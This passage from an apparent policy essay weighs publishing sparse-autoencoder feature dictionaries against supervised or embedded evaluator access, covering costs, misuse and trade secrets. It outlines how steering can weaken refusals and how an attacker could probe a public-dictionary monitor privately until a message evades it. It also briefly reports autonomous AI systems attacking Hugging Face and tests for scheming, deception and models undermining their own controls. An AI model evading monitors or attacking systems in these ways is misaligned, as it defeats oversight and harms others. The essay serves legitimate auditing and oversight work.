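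The table extends the calculation to larger projects. The full suite follows the pattern of Gemma Scope, with dictionaries for three places in each layer and about five sparsity levels for each place. The last row uses the numbers of features and tokens that OpenAI reported for its GPT-4 dictionary. GPT-4's width is not public, so the row still uses the width of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Project | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost of computing | Activations, if stored |
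|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 billion | 102 | $300–$600 | 16 TB |
| One layer | 8 billion | 810 | $2,400–$4,900 | 131 TB |
| All 80 layers | 1 billion | 455 | $1,300–$2,700 | 1.3 PB |
| All 80 layers | 8 billion | 3,600 | $11,000–$22,000 | 10.5 PB |
| Full suite | 8 billion | 44,000 | $129,000–$261,000 | 31 PB |
| One layer, 16 million features | 40 billion | 48,000 | $140,000–$284,000 | 655 TB |

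These figures cover one successful run of each project and leave out failed attempts, labelling and salaries. The assumed speed may also be too high for running the model. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each GPU, a little over a quarter of the assumed rate. At that speed, the cheapest project would cost about $1,000 at the lower price, which is still not much.

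Small dictionaries have been cheap to train in practice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, each on roughly 500 million tokens, in about 60 hours on two GPUs. All 30 would cost about $270 at Amazon's price of $2.21 per hour for a similar chip. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one dictionary for a language model took about 24 hours on a single GPU.

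### Who could pay for one

Most university groups can afford a single-layer dictionary but not a full suite. The US National Science Foundation's CAREER award, a major grant for junior faculty, provides at least $400,000 over five years, which also has to cover students and overheads. The full suite in the table would take a third to two thirds of the award. The 80-layer project with 8 billion tokens would take 3% to 5%, and paying the person running it would probably cost more than the GPUs.

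Shared public computers could handle even the full suite. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, so 44,000 GPU-hours would take about eight hours on the whole machine. But researchers have to apply for time on it and compete with researchers from every other field that uses it.

Government institutes have more money. The UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The computing for a full suite of dictionaries would take less than half a percent of its annual budget. Such institutes are limited more by specialist staff, who would have to put other tests aside to build a dictionary that the company may already have.

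Money doesn't guarantee access to GPUs either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand rental capacity as sold out across all GPU types in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Prices also vary between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions stood at $2.74 per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

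Individuals build dictionaries for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia lists one for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The claim that most outsiders cannot build their own is therefore too strong for a single layer of a medium-sized open model, but it holds for full suites of dictionaries and for most dictionaries of very large models.

Outsiders can't build a dictionary for a closed model, whatever their budget, because they can't collect its activations. The case for publishing those dictionaries therefore doesn't depend on the cost figures above. Given those figures, though, the expense of training is a poor excuse for a company not to have a dictionary at all.

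### Whether cheaper methods remove the need

Outsiders could avoid most of the storage by streaming, which means training the dictionary on activations as the model produces them and then discarding them. They would need to keep only a buffer for shuffling. Google shuffled about a million activations at a time. At width 8,192, that buffer would take 16 gigabytes, less than the memory of one H100.

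Google nevertheless chose to store its activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them again, though they note that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. Storage also let them retrain any dictionary with different settings. The balance is different for a group that rents everything. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly a cloud provider's list price, 1.3 petabytes costs about $26,000 per month. Running the 70-billion-parameter model again over the same billion tokens costs about $300 to $600, or perhaps four times that at Goodfire's speed. Streaming is clearly cheaper for that group, as long as it knows in advance which settings it wants. The huge storage figures for Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are therefore weak evidence that outsiders can't build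 dictionaries.

An auditor may also need only one layer. If one was enough for Anthropic's search for deception and reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview, it could be enough for an outsider's. But Anthropic's staff could train a dictionary on another layer whenever they wanted, while an outsider on a small budget has to choose a layer before knowing where the interesting features are.

One layer is also not enough to trace how the model reached an answer, and Lieberum and colleagues considered a comprehensive suite essential for this. Cross-layer transcoders need the most hardware. For the 80-layer model, with 65,536 features at each layer, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 1.8 trillion parameters, against 86 billion for 80 separate dictionaries. Holding it in memory would take about 45 H100s. Groups with less hardware can use tools such as a training library from the nonprofit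 EleutherAI. Neuronpedia lists open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but those models are far smaller than the ones people want to audit.

Training methods have also become more efficient. A dictionary normally has a fixed sparsity level, so Google trained several versions for each layer. The method in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains one dictionary that works at many levels, with almost no increase in time per training step. Using it in place of the five versions in the full suite above would cut the cost from $129,000 to about $28,000 at the lower GPU price. McDougall and colleagues also saved effort by starting the dictionaries for chat models from those for the base models, and the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones.

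Shortcuts for training dictionaries help outsiders more if companies publish theirs. A group that downloads Google's dictionary for a base model can adapt it to a chat version instead of starting from scratch, though it would need to test whether the dictionary still fits the changed model. Cheaper training also helps the companies, which can spend the savings on larger dictionaries for larger models. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful dictionary for a smaller model, but that a model like Kimi K2 needs billions.

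### Running the model still costs money

If a company publishes a dictionary, outsiders do not have to pay to train one, but they still have to pay to run the model. For the largest models, the cost of running the model can soon exceed the cost of training the dictionary.

Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, using both for 100 hours would cost about $590. DeepSeek R1 needs at least 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. An auditor would probably rent two eight-GPU machines, which would cost between $4,700 and $9,600 for 100 hours. In 30 hours, those 16 GPUs would provide the 480 GPU-hours Goodfire needed to collect all its activations from Kimi K2.

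This objection is strong for models of that size, but two points weaken it. First, an auditor with a published dictionary pays only for the hours of use, while an auditor without one must also pay to train a dictionary and have the skill to do it. Second, many people can share one running copy of the model, as users of Neuronpedia do with Llama 3.3 70B. For a closed model, only the company or someone it trusts with the weights could offer this.

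### Many independent eyes

Publishing a dictionary also lets more people examine its features, which would matter even if training were free. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features. Spending one minute on each would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. Automatic labelling makes this manageable, but someone still has to decide which labels to doubt and which features to investigate, and a company's own team will not think of everything.

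There is some evidence that outsiders do examine published dictionaries. Google credits Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, on finding secrets that a model knows and on training safer models. McDougall and colleagues also report that a newer training technique resolved certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope, though they don't say whether Google or outsiders found the flaws. Two other studies are clearer examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested 50 published SAEs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders with plain neurons. Both studies checked whether the tools work as claimed without needing a publisher's permission.

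Google has invited more of this work. The open problems that McDougall and colleagues list for outsiders include whether SAEs beat simple baselines on practical tasks, whether they merge unrelated features to keep the number of active ones low, and whether they can reveal a model that plans deceptively or pursues hidden goals. An unfavorable answer to any of these questions would embarrass a company that relied on its dictionary as evidence of safety, so it is useful that outsiders can look for one.

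A shared dictionary also makes findings easier to check. If one group reports that a feature becomes active when a model cheats, another group can test the same feature on different prompts. Groups that each train their own dictionaries will get partly different features, so they may not be able to tell whether they disagree about the model or have just divided its activations differently.

But if a dictionary's training missed a concept, everyone who relies on that dictionary will miss it too, and their agreement would give false reassurance. Publication also does not ensure that anyone examines the features that matter for safety. Academics choose problems that lead to publishable papers, and nobody has a duty to examine the rest of the features.

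Publishing more than one dictionary for the same layer makes it less likely that all auditors will miss the same features. For some of its Gemma 3 dictionaries, Google released extra versions that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature in one version can look for it in the others before reporting it. Where the model's weights are public, an outside group could run a stronger check by training its own dictionary, because it could also change the training text and the method.

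## The case against publishing: misuse, trade secrets and rivals

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". This is Anthropic's clearest public argument for withholding safety information. It could apply to feature dictionaries, although it does not mention them.

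Anthropic has withheld evidence for commercial reasons, which has somewhat damaged its credibility. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the material was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers", and declined to give it to the committee. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

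A person familiar with AI companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). A feature dictionary for Claude or GPT-4 would probably fall into that overlap, since it describes the inside of a commercial product.

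The case for keeping dictionaries private rests on five risks. The test for each is what a dictionary would let someone do that they could not do otherwise, and that depends heavily on whether they have the model's weights.

### Steering a model away from its safeguards

Steering can weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, acknowledges that steering can "elicit jailbreaks and additional capabilities of models". A jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Goodfire presented this as an advantage, because friendly testers can use steering to find weaknesses first, and worked with Haize Labs, a testing company, to demonstrate this. But if anyone can download a dictionary, attackers can use it to find weaknesses too.

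Defenders can use the same features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features involved in refusal, which made a model more robust against jailbreaks but reduced its general abilities. On its Gemma Scope page, Google recommends the second suite for diagnosing jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms, so it evidently decided that the help to defenders outweighed any help to attackers.

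The better reply is that anyone who can steer an open-weight model has its weights, and can therefore retrain it to refuse less. A dictionary saves that person some effort and gives them labels to search, but misuse was already possible without it. It matters most to people who can run a model but lack the skill to retrain it.

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) judged that publishing SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models themselves did not seem capable enough. That judgement was not based on an experiment, and it is now dated. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee attributed the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the United States partly to their "near-frontier performance". Weakening the safeguards of a more capable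 model can do more harm, but this is equally true when they are weakened by retraining, so the dictionary's share of the risk need not have grown.

### How Goodfire handled harmful features

Goodfire filtered what it released because of these risks. Its first public interface, in September 2024, let people chat with Llama 3 8B and adjust its features. Before the launch, Goodfire removed many harmful features and their sample texts, and added filters for what users typed and what the model wrote. McGrath describes the same approach for Ember, the company's later interface for developers, in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could ask for the removed features by email, and the company assessed each request.

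The filters on inputs and outputs worked only while Goodfire was running the model. When it published dictionaries for download in January 2025, Goodfire could still use only one of these technical measures, removing features. According to the download page for the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, Goodfire removed "toxic features" before release but would consider researchers' requests for them. Users must also accept Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

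McGrath and colleagues reported removing about 30% of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one. These figures overstate the filtering by an unknown amount because they include dead features, which never activate. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which came from the real chatbot conversations Goodfire used as training text.

Some features with worrying labels remain in the public 70B dictionary. For example, a language model labelled feature 38228 "provide harmful output", and the words the feature promotes include "hurt", "harm" and "produce". Its Neuronpedia page shows no texts that activate it, so a visitor can't tell from the page whether the feature helps the model to cause harm or to recognise a harmful request. Goodfire may have missed the feature or judged it harmless.

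Filtering of this kind makes audits harder, because a cautious publisher is most likely to remove the features that an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour most needs. The auditor also can't easily tell a well-meant deletion from one that hides a fault. Meanwhile, someone with the weights and a few hundred dollars can train a new dictionary for the same layer with nothing removed. Goodfire gives the missing features to researchers on request, which reduces the problem for auditors, but the company decides who counts as a researcher.

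### Exposing a company's own monitors

A company can use features, or simpler probes that read the same activations, to monitor a model for misuse. Someone who knew exactly what the monitor measures could try to word a harmful request to avoid detection.

The evidence for this risk is indirect. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic says the full version has more detail on, among other things, "information that could enable threat actors". It evidently regards some details of its safeguards as useful to attackers, but that isn't evidence that a dictionary would be. Anthropic's feature-based search on Claude Mythos Preview covered transcripts from training, where no outside attacker could have interfered.

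An attacker who had a closed model's dictionary still couldn't compute how strongly a message activates a feature. They might learn what kind of content the monitor detects, but they would still have to test each message by sending it to the service, as they do now. Each attempt gives the company another chance to notice them.

The risk is greater for a business that offers an open-weight model to customers and monitors it with a public dictionary. An attacker can download both and test messages in private until one gets past the monitor. The business can defend itself by training a private dictionary or probe on the same model, which takes little compute for one layer. A company that publishes a dictionary for its closed model could also keep a second, private one for monitoring. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the two dictionaries would overlap, since both describe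 the same activations.

### Revealing layer width and other design details

The shape of a dictionary's matrices reveals the width of the model's activations, so publishing a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would have revealed that model's width. A dictionary for every layer would also reveal the number of layers. Together, the two figures give a rough size for an ordinary transformer, which by a common rule of thumb has 12 × layers × width² parameters. For Llama 3.3 70B this gives 12 × 80 × 8,192² ≈ 64 billion, close to the actual 70 billion. The rule fails for a mixture of experts, where most of the parameters are not used for any given token. Kimi K2 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so the rule gives about 38 billion parameters, but the model has a trillion.

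A feature dictionary reveals the width of a model's internal vectors, which is already public for open-weight models. For a closed model the width may be new information, but its value to a rival is doubtful. A competitor who learns that the vectors are 8,192 numbers long still doesn't know what data the company used or how it trained the model. Outsiders can also sometimes work out the width without a dictionary. In 2024 researchers recovered it for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from numerical outputs of the public service, and OpenAI then restricted those outputs.

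The labels could reveal more than the matrices. When McGrath and colleagues mapped the features of Llama 3.3 70B, they found many that respond to special formatting tokens or to text repeated in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cut-off date. A dictionary for a closed model might similarly expose the format of hidden instructions or the kinds of exercise used in training, which is closer to the "training information" that Anthropic wants to protect. A company could withhold those labels, but an outsider with access to live activations could write new ones.

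### Revealing private or copyrighted text

If a company took the example passages for its features from its training data or its customers' conversations, publishing them could expose personal information, confidential code or copyrighted text. With millions of features and several passages for each, nobody could check them all by hand.

But the passages don't have to come from private data. Neuronpedia made its page for one Gemma Scope feature by running the model on 36,864 passages from "pile-uncopyrighted", a public dataset with copyrighted material filtered out. A company could do the same for a closed model. It could also publish the matrices without any passages, as Alibaba in effect did when it released Qwen-Scope but withheld the training text.

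Public text has a drawback, though. Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on ordinary web text transferred less well to chat than ones trained on chat data. It suspected that features controlling the model's style occur on special tokens that appear only in chats. Example passages chosen from web pages could miss the same features. Public chat collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Goodfire used, partly solve this problem, but they may contain few of the long coding sessions an auditor of an agent would want.

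Labels can leak private information too, if a feature responds to one person's name or to a secret project. Automated screening would catch many of these cases but miss some. This risk justifies care with labels and passages, but it is a weak reason to withhold the matrices, which contain no readable text.

### Helping rivals build stronger models

Understanding a system often makes it easier to improve. Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that sustained study of attention mechanisms, including their odd tendency to concentrate on a few tokens, has led to numerous fundamental improvements. Much of that study was informal and mixed with trial and error. Potts concludes that researchers should look for methods with a clear path from analysis to a better model. If they find such methods, the case for secrecy will become stronger.

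The advances Potts describes have so far come from ideas about how transformers work in general, not from a list of one model's features. Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods for training dictionaries in 2024, and OpenAI released its code. A competitor can use those methods on its own models, where it can also act on what it learns. If it had the dictionaries that the two companies withheld, it would learn which concepts a particular version of Claude or GPT-4 represents, but would find it hard to use that knowledge to build a better model.

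A company can also gain from a rival through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from models including Claude and GPT. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies asked developers to treat a model's outputs as something that can be stolen.

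These accusations concern text the models generated, including their reasoning. A dictionary contains no such text and can't produce any, so the accusations are a poor argument for withholding one. They apply more to an interface that returns live feature strengths, which a rival might collect in bulk and use as an extra training signal.

### The 2023 debate on publishing interpretability research

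AI safety researchers argued about these questions before any company had a dictionary for a large commercial model. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might make models more capable faster than it makes them safer. They thought the answer varied by project, and proposed "differential publishing", in which researchers would first show work that might greatly increase capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and would publish the rest widely.

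Hobbhahn and Chan conceded that detailed study of trained networks had so far produced very few gains in capability, but this did not reassure them, because it might only show that the tools were still weak. A tool good enough to make models much safer would probably also help people build stronger ones. They also expected a small number of publications to account for most of the effect, so a series of harmless releases is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

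The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed sharply:

- Neel Nanda, who later worked on Gemma Scope, wanted a large, open field that included academics. Nanda thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard and that worrying about indirect effects was mostly paralysing.
- Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ideally have had a large community that shared its research freely among members, kept it from everyone else and promised not to use it to advance capabilities.
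- Stephen Casper, later the lead author of the paper on black-box audits, pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse. Casper also thought that research too risky to publish was often better not done at all.

Another contributor expected that understanding a model well enough to detect deception would carry a high risk of massive capability gains. In the comments, a reader praised Anthropic's early work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had been harmful, because the work had helped inspire new architectures.

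One such architecture, H3, helped start the debate. Its designers drew on interpretability research into how transformers recall and copy earlier text. *Interpretability externalities case study* examines H3 as a possible example of safety research speeding up AI. In a comment on it, Chan wrote that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Another commenter added that attempts to build extra structure into neural networks nearly always lose out in the end, with a few exceptions such as attention.

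Hobbhahn and Chan considered something close to a feature dictionary, a sparse coding scheme, which they said was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that decoded features throughout a network. SAEs belong to this family of methods, so under differential publishing an ordinary SAE would be fairly safe to release. A transcoder calls for more caution because it imitates part of the model's computation.

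Anthropic's treatment of METR's report looks much like differential publishing, since a trusted organisation saw the evidence and the public saw a redacted version. But the person deciding what is too dangerous to publish now usually works for a company with a commercial interest in secrecy. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal works only if someone can separate safety motives from commercial ones, which is difficult because "could accelerate other AI developers" could be either a safety concern or a business concern.

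### What a dictionary adds with and without the weights

For an open-weight model, a published dictionary mainly saves an attacker time and money. A skilled attacker gains little, because they could retrain the model or build a dictionary themselves. Someone less skilled may gain more, especially from a website that runs the model for them, but its operator can filter requests and block users. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same weights, giving only one group the dictionary, and comparing how far and how fast each could weaken the safeguards. Without such a result, the estimate that publishing adds little risk is based on reasoning about what people with the weights can already do.

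For a closed model, the dictionary would give outsiders information they couldn't easily produce themselves, but they could do much less with it. They couldn't steer the model through the ordinary service or practice evading its monitors. The remaining risks are that the dictionary would reveal design details, hints about training and, if the company is careless, private text.

If someone later stole or leaked the model's weights, a published dictionary would immediately become usable, and the company couldn't recall it. Goodfire retired its demonstration and interface in February 2026, but anyone who had downloaded its dictionaries could keep using them. Even so, anyone able to steal and run a frontier model could probably afford to train a dictionary for it.

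## The case for supervised access instead of publication

Auditors need to use a model's internals, but they can do so without having copies of them. A dictionary for Claude or GPT-4 is of little use to an outsider without live activations, but an auditor could use it with them through an interface that the company runs, or in a room on its premises. The auditor could carry out all six steps of an audit this way while the company kept the weights and the matrices.

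Supervised access avoids most of the risks of publishing, since no copy of the dictionary leaves the company. But the company decides who gets in, what they can use and how long they can stay.

### From structured access to research interfaces

Toby Shevlane described the general idea in 2022 as structured access, in which a developer controls how people use a model instead of handing it out. Bucknall and Trager (2023) applied the idea to outside research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They classified the kinds of access a researcher might need, counted how often published safety studies had relied on each, and interviewed researchers about what they lacked. Insufficient access often limited the work, but the access needed varied widely between fields. Bucknall and Trager recommended research interfaces that would give each project only the access it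 needed.

That principle suits a researcher with a fixed question better than it suits an auditor. Someone looking for problems that nobody has thought of can't say in advance which layer or which features will matter.

In their 2024 paper on black-box access, Casper and colleagues argued that companies could open a model's internals to auditors at little risk to security by combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguard is an interface through which auditors run experiments remotely. The physical one is a secure workplace at the company, which is roughly what embedded evaluators now have. Contracts and penalties for leaks can support either arrangement.

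### How a remote interface works

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, already works this way for open-weight models. It keeps large models running on shared hardware. Researchers write experiments with a software library called NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). An experiment goes through five steps:

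1. The researcher writes a short program that names a model, a prompt, the layers to read and any changes to make there.
2. The library turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to the server. The model never runs on the researcher's computer.
3. The server checks that it permits those operations.
4. The server runs the model. At each layer the researcher named, it copies the activations or changes them, and then lets the model continue.
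5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

A company could run the same kind of service for a closed model and decide which values to return to auditors. In the toy example from the first section, the model's activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary turns it into a strength of 5 for the feature "scam email". An auditor who receives (3, 4) can apply any dictionary or probe to it, but one who receives only "scam email: 5" has to rely on the company's dictionary and can't see what it leaves out.

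Goodfire's Ember was closer to the second design. Customers could use Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama models to search for features by keyword, see which ones a conversation activated, compare two sets of conversations and steer the model. Ember required much less skill to use than NDIF, but users could find only what those dictionaries contained.

Returning features also sends out far less data than returning raw activations. Suppose an auditor studies a coding agent's 100,000-token transcript at one layer of a model, where each token's activation has 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the raw activations take up about 1.6 gigabytes. If the interface returns only the 100 strongest features for each token, using six bytes per feature to store its identifier and strength, the total is about 60 megabytes.

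A company worried about copying could limit how many such transcripts an auditor can examine. A limit of 200 would give the auditor 20 million tokens, a fiftieth of the billion assumed earlier for training a one-layer dictionary. An auditor who wanted an independent dictionary would then have to train it on the company's machines.

Some limits of this kind are reasonable, because an interface can reveal more than its operator intends. If it returned both the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer without restriction, a user could use them to train a transcoder, an approximate copy of that layer.

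Unlike publication, remote access also lets whoever runs the server see every prompt the auditor sends and every feature the auditor looks up. A company could therefore learn what an audit is testing and adjust the model before the audit ends. An independent host could reduce this problem, but the company would have to trust that host with the weights.

No company is known to offer outsiders an interface like NDIF for a leading closed model. AI companies have so far given outsiders access mainly by bringing evaluators inside.

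### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

Outside testing began with access to models before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's programme to GPT-4, when outside teams received early versions of the model. For GPT-5, outside teams tested for scheming, deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone on long tasks, among other things.

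Some companies have also let outsiders test models that they used only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. The companies told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

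In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three general reasons to go further and have external evaluators work inside AI companies: a model can do serious harm during internal use, long before release; the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model; and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

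The last reason is also the main one for wanting access to activations, which a place inside the company does not automatically bring.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

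### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a six-member METR team had started work. Anthropic gave the team company hardware and a place to work. The team has almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

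Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes. So METR can tell the public how large it thinks a risk is, but may not be able to show why.

The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research followed these terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

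Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear, because readers have to rely on an expert's summary when another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI set out its terms in stages. In September it published principles for outside assessments, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. For tests of its safeguards, such as whether they survive jailbreaks, it proposed "grey box access", a term that Casper and colleagues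 use for a partial view of a model's internals.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit Transluce, which studies model behaviour. The programme's rules provide for a secure on-site environment, a dispute procedure, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest.

Transluce's pilot shows how such an assessment proceeds. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms:

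- OpenAI reviews and approves the staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- They work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, on devices that OpenAI provides.
- They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw chains of thought. They can also read many past transcripts, selected tests for misbehaviour and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.
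- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce controls the content of its report, except that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings, including those withheld from the public, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

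Apollo has a larger team and more time. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will publish two reports. As with Transluce, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but not, Apollo says, merely because a finding is unfavourable.

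Apollo also accepted a limit on publishing what OpenAI employees told its staff, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

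The table compares these arrangements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training that uses rewards.

| Evaluator and company | Time and staff | What the company opens | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, six people | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
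| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Redactions, and a rule on employees' statements |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase and a planned second study of monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run |
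| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts, selected tests and safety documents | Redactions, and no public results on internal-only models |

### Whether any evaluator can use activations or a dictionary

Only Goodfire's agreement clearly covers what happens inside a model. OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will "use the Goodfire platform to analyze model internals", which requires access to activations. The description Mowshowitz quotes doesn't mention a feature dictionary. Goodfire has trained dictionaries for several open-weight models and could train one for an OpenAI model, but it could also use probes or other methods.

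Goodfire's assignment is only partly an audit. Its main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The work is primarily for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

Goodfire also has commercial ties to both companies. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, and reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with it several times while OpenAI staff were investigating the summer's security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition, which is some evidence of its independence, but outsiders would still want to know about these ties when deciding how far to trust its findings.

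The access that OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce, Apollo and METR doesn't expressly include activations or dictionaries. Raw chains of thought are text that the model writes, though they are easy to mistake for internals because companies usually keep them private. METR's access to checkpoints lets it sample answers from different stages of training, which doesn't require reading activations. Transluce may use some of its own tools on the models, and Apollo will receive tools and computing power for independent tests. Either arrangement could involve activations, but neither guarantees access to them.

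It is less clear whether METR can run Anthropic's feature dictionaries on Claude. It may be able to if Anthropic's own risk assessment team can, but public accounts of METR's access refer to tools and systems in general, and METR is not known to have used a Claude dictionary. An evaluator can therefore have very broad access and still not carry out the kind of audit that a published dictionary is meant to support.

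### Criticisms and the companies' replies

Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators, says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and describes the pilot as a first step towards a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

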